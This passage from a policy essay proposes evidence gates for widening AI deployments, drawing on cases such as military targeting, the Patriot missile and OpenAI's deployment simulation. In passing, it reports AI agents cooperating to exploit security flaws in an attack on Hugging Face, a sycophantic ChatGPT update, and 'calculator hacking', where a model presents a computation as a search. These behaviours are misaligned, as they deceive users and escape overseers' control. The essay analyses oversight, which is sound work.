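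But their own results show how easily people can read too much into a record. They considered software that decides when a self-driving car must intervene. Such software can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They calculated how much more failure-free operation a cautious assessor would need to regain 95% confidence after a single failure. The answer could be about a thousand times larger when the calculation distinguished the two kinds of failure than when it lumped them together. Under weaker assumptions about how well such software can perform, no amount was enough. A plain count of errors can therefore mislead even a careful assessor. The hospital sepsis tool illustrates the problem, because its false alerts are obvious while its missed cases are hidden.

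### When the assumptions fail

**Independent uses.** Three thousand prompts from one office in a quiet month may all test much the same thing. If they amount to only 30 independent trials, the bound is 1 in 10. Salako and Muhammad found that if a cautious assessor doubts that the trials are independent, a longer clean run first raises their confidence and then lowers it, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run could come from a reliable system or from conditions that stayed easy throughout, and more uses of the same kind can't show which. This is a worst-case calculation, and most assessors would stay more confident, but it is a good reason to seek varied and difficult conditions instead of just more uses.

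A pilot is more informative when it resembles full use. Patriot batteries restarted every 8 hours could have run for years without missing a Scud because of the clock fault, but thousands of these short runs would have given almost no evidence about the 100-hour run at Dhahran.

Learning by deploying makes this harder, because each correction changes the system that the record describes. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant updates or changes in operating conditions. If a pilot has 100 uses a day and the developer replaces the system every 30 days, each version gets at most 3,000 uses, so its own record can't establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The developer can carry over some evidence if it has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe, but the April 2025 ChatGPT update shows that it can't assume this.

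**Known probabilities.** Nobody knows that a new system has a 0.8 probability of being sound, but this matters less with a good pilot. If *d* is 0.9, expanding after a quiet pilot is worthwhile when the probability that the system is sound is above 44%, so people who disagree widely about the odds can still agree on the plan. If *d* is 0.5, the probability has to exceed 80%, and the decision depends on a guess about the odds.

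The developer may not know *d* either, and can't estimate it from a pilot that finds no errors, because the system may be sound or its flaws may have gone unobserved. Planting known errors gives an estimate, but only for the kinds of errors that testers thought to plant. The sizes of the gain and the loss are uncertain too. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which allowing for future information justified more conservation, but made less difference than estimating the forests' ordinary values correctly.

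**A bounded loss.** If the loss is 8,000 instead of 80, the pilot's chance of catching an error, *d*, must be above 99.5% before expansion is worthwhile. To show this with 95% confidence under the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to plant 600 errors and the pilot would have to catch them all. If the loss is human extinction, as MIRI fears, no realistic pilot would meet the standard.

People can misuse this argument by assigning an unlimited loss to whichever choice they dislike. Waiting may also cause permanent losses, such as malaria deaths that a working gene drive would have prevented. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where acting early may waste money irrecoverably and acting late allows permanent damage. When both choices are irreversible, the value of keeping options open does not automatically favour delay, so the developer has to compare the two losses.

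The 3/*n* rule applies when failures occur by chance at a fixed rate, which may not hold as a deployment grows. An attacker who has found a way to trick a system may wait to use it until the system guards something valuable, in which case a pilot with nothing worth stealing won't reveal that weakness. Some failures also appear only, or more often, at larger scale. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed the cooperation between agents behind the attack on Hugging Face, and a mutation that blocks a gene drive is more likely to appear among billions of wild mosquitoes than among 600 in a cage.

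For faults like these, *d* may be close to zero however long the pilot lasts. To find them, the developer has to deliberately create the conditions that expose them, for example by paying skilled people to attack the system or by running many copies together in isolation. As that attack showed, such a test may need as much containment as the deployment itself.

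## What should be shown before use is widened

In all eight cases, somebody used a system, or planned to, before knowing how it would fail, but the cases have little else in common. The lags for OpenAI's agents in the table start from 27 June 2026, when on-call responders connected the agents' message board to the evaluation.

| Case | Who could see the error | Detection lag | Correction lag | What rollback or repair restored | What stayed lost |
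|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Anyone with an account | About 3 days | About 2 days | The March version, for everyone | Whatever people had done on its advice |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | OpenAI staff, in separate teams | 46 days | 32 days | Servers and credentials | Control of the copied data |
| Patriot, 1991 and 2003 | Crews with data recorders (1991); testers and exercise staff (2003) | Unknown (1991); found in exercises from 1988 (2003) | 15 days (1991); more than 10 years (2003) | An accurate clock; stricter firing rules | Three aircrew, and perhaps the 28 soldiers at Dhahran |
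| Language models on classified networks | Mostly military and intelligence users | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | An intelligence analyst | About 10 years (the analyst noticed after about 3) | Not public | Nothing | 156 lives, by the local prosecutor's count |
| NSA alert list, 2006 to 2009 | NSA technical staff | 967 days | Under 5 weeks | The court's limits on automatic checks | The privacy of people whose records the NSA had checked |
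| Microsoft's cloud, 2022 to 2025 | Unit 8200, and perhaps some Microsoft staff in Israel | About 3.5 years | 50 days | Microsoft stopped supplying some services | The callers' privacy, and any harm from arrests or airstrikes |
| Gene drives | Researchers, in cages | No wild release yet | No wild release yet | Researchers can empty a cage | Nothing in the wild so far |

In at least four cases (the ChatGPT update, OpenAI's agents, the Patriot and Minab), someone noticed signs of the error before anyone with authority acted. Giving that person a more direct way to reach someone who could stop the system would have helped these organisations more than better instruments.

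Correction was fastest where a single organisation ran the system on its own machines and wanted it fixed, but took years where it required changing what soldiers were taught.

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often learning by deploying fails. OpenAI has released many updates that caused no scandal, and nobody has counted them alongside the failures. The detection lags are also biased because they exclude errors that nobody has found, so the true average may be longer than these figures suggest. But errors caught and fixed within the hour rarely attract an investigation, and including them would shorten the average.

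### Six gates

The following six gates combine lessons from the cases with the arithmetic on pilots. No regulator or developer uses them as a set, and someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

| Gate | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| A measured chance of catching errors | Testers plant realistic errors without warning, and operators report at least the share agreed beforehand | Nobody has run the test, or the developer cites a low number of complaints instead |
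| A reporting route to someone able to stop the system | Test alerts from ordinary users reach that person within the time limit, and the person stops the system in a drill | Alerts end with a team that can only give advice |
| A rehearsed rollback with a time limit | Operators remove the system in a timed drill and carry on working without it | The plan exists only on paper, or nobody has tried the replacement |
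| A cap on permanent harm before correction | Measured error rates and lags keep the expected harm below a figure set beforehand | There is no figure, or meeting it needs shorter lags than any drill has achieved |
| Independent access to records | An outside inspector picks cases at random and can follow each one from input to consequence | The developer or operator picks the cases, or the records leave out what happened next |
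| A pilot that resembles full use | The pilot included the tasks, running times, pace and number of copies planned for full use | Full use will involve an important condition that the pilot never included |

Planting more errors gives testers a more precise estimate of how many errors operators report. If operators report 45 of 50 (90%), testers can be 95% confident only that the true reporting rate is above about 80%. If operators report all five of five, that lower bound is only about 55%. Someone other than the developer should choose the errors, and most should be errors that leave no visible trace, like the sepsis tool's missed cases.

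The cap on permanent harm limits how widely operators may use the system:

largest permitted use per day = permitted harm ÷ (error rate × share of errors that do permanent harm × total lag in days)

The total lag is the detection lag plus the correction lag, and the drills give realistic figures for both. If a rollback that should take 5 days takes 30 in the drill, the permitted use has to fall. The cap is only an average, so an unlucky operator could exceed it, and it is little help in judging a system whose first error could be catastrophic.

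A system that cannot pass the rollback gate need not be banned. Regulators have released insects that nobody could recall, sometimes with excellent results. But without a rollback the correction lag has no end, so the developer has to show beforehand that any harm from an error would be small, or smaller than the harm of waiting.

Developers also have to pass the gates again after important changes. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that governments should repeat their legal review of a weapon when its software changes beyond a certain threshold. She wants contracts to oblige the supplier to accept these reviews and make the changes reviewers require. This would have been useful with the Patriot, whose known faults outlasted several upgrades. A full review of every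 update would be impractical for a model that changes monthly, so reviewers would need a quick set of standard tests for small updates and a clear rule about what counts as a large one.

### How existing rules compare

The rule closest to these gates is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was the directive's current version when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use.

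Before the second approval, the officials check that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that operators have clear procedures for switching off its functions. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is unusually good because it makes the developer demonstrate a short correction lag before deployment.

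The directive, however, sets no numbers. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" and reprogramming to have "sufficient rapidity". *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) recommends that governments tell suppliers what error rates and confidence thresholds they will accept, and keep enough expertise of their own to test suppliers' claims. Without such figures, two honest officials could disagree about whether the same test results meant the weapon had passed.

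The exemptions are a bigger problem. The senior reviews do not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes systems that find possible targets for operators or rank the targets operators have selected. The reviews also do not cover supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot in automatic mode, guarding an air base against ballistic missiles, would probably be exempt on this ground. The directive still requires rigorous testing of both kinds of weapon, but the senior officials don't have to see the results. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system.

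*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, it would have to account for software like Maven as well as the missile. That makes sense, since the error at Minab was in the choice of target and the missiles seem to have worked as intended.

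The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of these waivers. Notice would let overseers count the waivers and see whether claims of urgent need had become routine, though it wouldn't prevent a bad waiver.

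The rules for the rest of national security changed in June 2026. Under President Biden, a 2024 memorandum and an accompanying framework had banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and to update Directive 3000.09.

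The new memorandum requires testing and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is a fair summary of what learning by deploying needs. But EPIC is right that it contains nothing like the old framework's banned uses and minimum practices. It also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting failures and recovering from them, but none of its orders use the term. The memorandum has a classified annex and called for several further policies, so officials may have addressed these omissions elsewhere.

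The revision of the directive was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argues that people often confuse the directive's categories. The memorandum also orders annual reviews of the directive, which CSIS notes has never had a fixed review schedule. Yearly revision could help the Pentagon learn from errors, but it also gives officials a regular chance to weaken rules that have slowed them down. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

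Some members of Congress want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would make the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also require a way for operators to intervene and a central collection of failures and near misses. These provisions nearly match the gates on records and reporting, and both parties accepted them in committee. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

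The European Union's AI Act is much stricter about civilian systems it considers high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. It requires automatic logs, human overseers who can stop the system, and reports of serious incidents. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. An employer may therefore have to keep better records of software that sorts job applications than an army does of software that sorts targets. EU governments had a legal reason for the exemption, since the EU treaties leave national security to them. The laws of war still apply, but they govern attacks and do not specify how many errors an army's software may make.

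Developers' frameworks mostly tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon needs stronger protection than one that could not. This approach is sensible for misuse but poorly suited to ordinary errors by a less capable model that an army has put to a dangerous use. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. Its rule that staff must pause agents after a serious alert is closer to the reporting gate, because it sets a time limit and makes stopping the default.

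### Simulating deployment

A developer can sometimes learn about errors in use without exposing anybody to them. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method it calls Deployment Simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just before an answer from the old model.
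2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. Other models search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After release, OpenAI makes the same count on real conversations and checks its forecast.

The last step is the best part of the design, because OpenAI learns from it how far to trust the method next time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report results from about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 comparable instances, a kind of forbidden content became much more or less common with a new model. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, predicted it in seven. The typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5.

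The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive, and on average no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI blames most of its largest errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real figures, but they had also changed the method after the model's release, so the test was not perfectly clean.

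The method cannot be expected to measure faults that appear in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so a service handling a million messages a day could produce up to five such faults daily without the simulation revealing them. It also simulates only one answer at a time, so it doesn't show how a person would change over weeks of talking to the new model. It might have caught the sycophantic update of April 2025, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, but only if the auditing models recognised flattery as a fault. It would have been much less likely to show what the flattery did to someone like Allan Brooks.

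Deployment Simulation also needs records of past use, so a developer has to deploy one model before it can simulate deploying the next. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files. These gaps matter for military use, because civilian chats contain few requests to reconcile two intelligence reports. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations, but forecasts based on one of these, WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data.

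The Pentagon could run the same method on its classified networks. Replaying real prompts would be more representative than its present tests with imitation ones, and the supplier would not need to see the real prompts. The Pentagon could also choose old prompts for which analysts have since learned the right answer, which OpenAI usually can't do.

OpenAI has extended the method to agents, using 120,000 records of its own employees' work with them. A second model imitates the files and websites that the agent would have used, so the agent never touches a live system. This is a clear advantage over the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But an imitation of a network is unlikely to contain the real network's unknown security flaws, which the agents exploited in that attack.

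Where there are no past records, operators can run a new system in the background while staff work as before without seeing its answers, and later compare its answers with theirs. This can reveal factual errors before they affect anyone, but it cannot show whether people would trust the system too much once they could see its answers, as happened with the Patriot.

### A summarising tool on a classified network

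A tool that summarises reports for analysts could probably pass all six gates. Testers can change a name or a date in some of the summaries and count how many of these errors the analysts report. Analysts can practise working without the tool by reading the original documents for a week. An inspector with clearance can compare a random sample of summaries with their sources without any text leaving the network.

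Suppose that one summary in 10,000 contains a serious error, one in 100 of those errors leads to permanent harm, and the two lags add up to 20 days. If an overseer accepts no more than one such harm, on average, before a correction, the limit on use is 1 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.01 × 20) = 50,000 summaries a day. If officers choosing targets start using the same tool, and one serious error in ten then leads to permanent harm, the limit drops to 5,000 a day even though the software is the same. The overseer therefore has to approve uses as well as tools, and a tool approved for background reading should need new approval before it supplies facts for an airstrike.

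The government would have to hold the power to stop the tool. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This addresses the Pentagon's fear of losing a model mid-operation. It also means the correction lag includes the time officials take to approve a correction, so a drill should include those officials.

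In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage the classification of sensitive information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the memo behind the pilot described the old procedures as dysfunctional and a danger to the department's mission. If the AI marks a harmless document secret, someone can lower the marking later, but if it marks a secret document as harmless and an official publishes it, nobody can make it secret again. A sensible pilot would therefore let the AI raise a marking by itself but require a person to approve any reduction, at least until testers had measured how often it missed a secret.

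### AI that proposes targets

The same calculation gives a much tighter limit for targets, because almost every wrong strike does permanent harm. Suppose that one proposed target in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. At about 340 strikes a day, the early pace of the war with Iran, the military would make an average of 0.17 wrong strikes a day, or 3.4 during a total lag of 20 days. To keep the average at one wrong strike during the lag, it would have to make no more than about 100 strikes a day or shorten the lag to less than six days.

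An army that goes to war already accepts that some of its strikes will be wrong. People may find it distasteful to set a permitted number, but stating one lets overseers argue about it. The right number depends on the alternative. If officers working without AI would make twice as many mistakes in hitting the same targets, a cap that ruled out the AI would lead to more deaths.

The pilot for such a tool should run in the background on old target lists that include buildings known to have changed, such as a barracks that became a clinic. Reviewers should then check its proposals at a wartime pace, because a test that gives them an hour for each target is a poor guide to how they will perform when they have ten minutes. The pilot should report results for fixed buildings and mobile missile launchers separately, so that an overseer can approve the tool for launchers while holding it back for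 buildings, which can wait.

Near misses are especially useful because they reveal errors before anyone is killed. A reviewer who rejects a proposed target because it is a school has found such an error, and a rise in these rejections would warn commanders early. The Senate committee's proposed collection of incidents would include near misses, but reviewers may stop reporting them unless they are protected from blame for slowing an operation.

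No public evidence shows that Maven has passed any of the six gates, though the Pentagon may hold classified test results that do. If so, an inspector could publicly confirm that the results exist and meet a stated threshold, without revealing any targets.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot meet the rollback requirement, because it cannot recall the copies. It also loses much of its ability to observe errors, since people run the model on their own machines and don't have to report problems. Learning by deploying can improve the next model, but nobody can force users of the published one to install a correction, so the case for publishing depends almost entirely on what the developer shows beforehand.

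OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further, so testing the model as released would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI took the attacker's role and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI rewarded the model for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on security contests.

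Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish the model.

This is a good test because it measures the harm that matters and does not rely on safeguards an attacker can remove. It is a much better precaution than the staged release of GPT-2. But it covered only two dangers and the training methods OpenAI knew in 2025. Someone may find a better method in 2028 and apply it to the same weights, so the evidence can go out of date after a release that can't be undone.

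Comparing a model with others already available can also mislead. If each new open model adds only 5% to what an attacker can do, every release looks minor, but after 20 releases the attacker can do about 2.7 times as much. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did.

Newer work tries to make the model itself harder to misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. The model resisted learning the missing material during further training on up to 300 million words and word fragments. It could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss. Filtering works best for specialised knowledge and is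 harder to apply to hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

A developer can also run the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time it can see errors, correct them and cancel the release. But it will not learn what people do with the model once they control it completely.

Publishing a model has advantages for the other gates. Anyone can inspect it, and an outside group can simulate its deployment on public conversations without the developer's permission. If an army runs an open model on its own machines, no supplier can switch it off, which satisfies NSPM-11. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, an open model did the analysis. These are good reasons to publish a model that passes a worst-case test, but not one that fails, because inspectors who find a dangerous ability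 after publication cannot remove it.

### Rivals, secrecy, delay and paperwork

One argument against waiting for evidence is that rivals will not wait. NSPM-11 argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. A developer may also fear losing the market to rivals. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided the company says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

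Fear of falling behind a rival is reasonable where being second means losing a war, but a rival's haste does not make one's own system more accurate. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot missile system's errors killed allied aircrew. Several of the gates also take little time, because testers can plant errors and operators can rehearse a rollback during a pilot that would have happened anyway. Goussac and Boulanin expect clear published requirements to speed up purchases, because suppliers would know from the start what they had to prove. The cap on permanent harm is the gate most likely to create a real disadvantage, since it directly limits use. An overseer can raise the cap in an emergency, but should then have to state the new figure.

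**Secrecy is sometimes necessary.** None of the gates requires publishing a prompt, a target or a source. Inspectors with clearance can review the secret material, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with the NSA's files. They can then publish the number of planted errors that operators caught. Each additional inspector could leak, but the added risk is small on a platform with more than a million users. Because secrecy rules out complaints from the people affected, operators of a secret system should have to catch a larger share of planted errors than operators of a public one.

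**People may die while a system is being tested.** This objection is sometimes decisive. If a system would save ten people a day and a test takes 30 days, the test has to prevent more than 300 deaths to be worth the wait. The calculation needs evidence for both figures, and officials who want to move fast rarely supply any for the lives they expect to save. An emergency also justifies skipping some steps more than others. Finding out whether a pilot resembles full use takes time, but keeping records takes almost none, and the US batteries that left their recorders off in 1991 saved no time by doing so. A waiver could therefore allow early use on condition that operators record everything and that use stops on a set date unless the system has passed the test.

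**Gates can become paperwork.** This is the hardest objection to answer, because it has already happened. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Even an organisation that completes its forms has little to learn from if it doesn't collect lessons systematically. After a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO recommended that each agency require officials to do this, and all four agreed.

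Gates also need people to run them. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. An understaffed office may approve whatever it is sent, because a refusal takes more work to justify than an approval. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill objected in 2025 that lawmakers were planning to roll back testing requirements just as the military sped up its purchases of AI.

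Most of the six gates rely on drills and planted errors because these are harder to fake than written assurances. A gate's record of refusals also helps show whether it works. If one system in ten has a serious flaw and the gate catches every flawed one, the chance that 40 systems in a row pass is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If all 40 did pass, either the systems were much better than expected, their makers had withdrawn the bad ones first, or the gate does not work. An overseer can test the gate by submitting a system with a known flaw and seeing whether anyone stops it.
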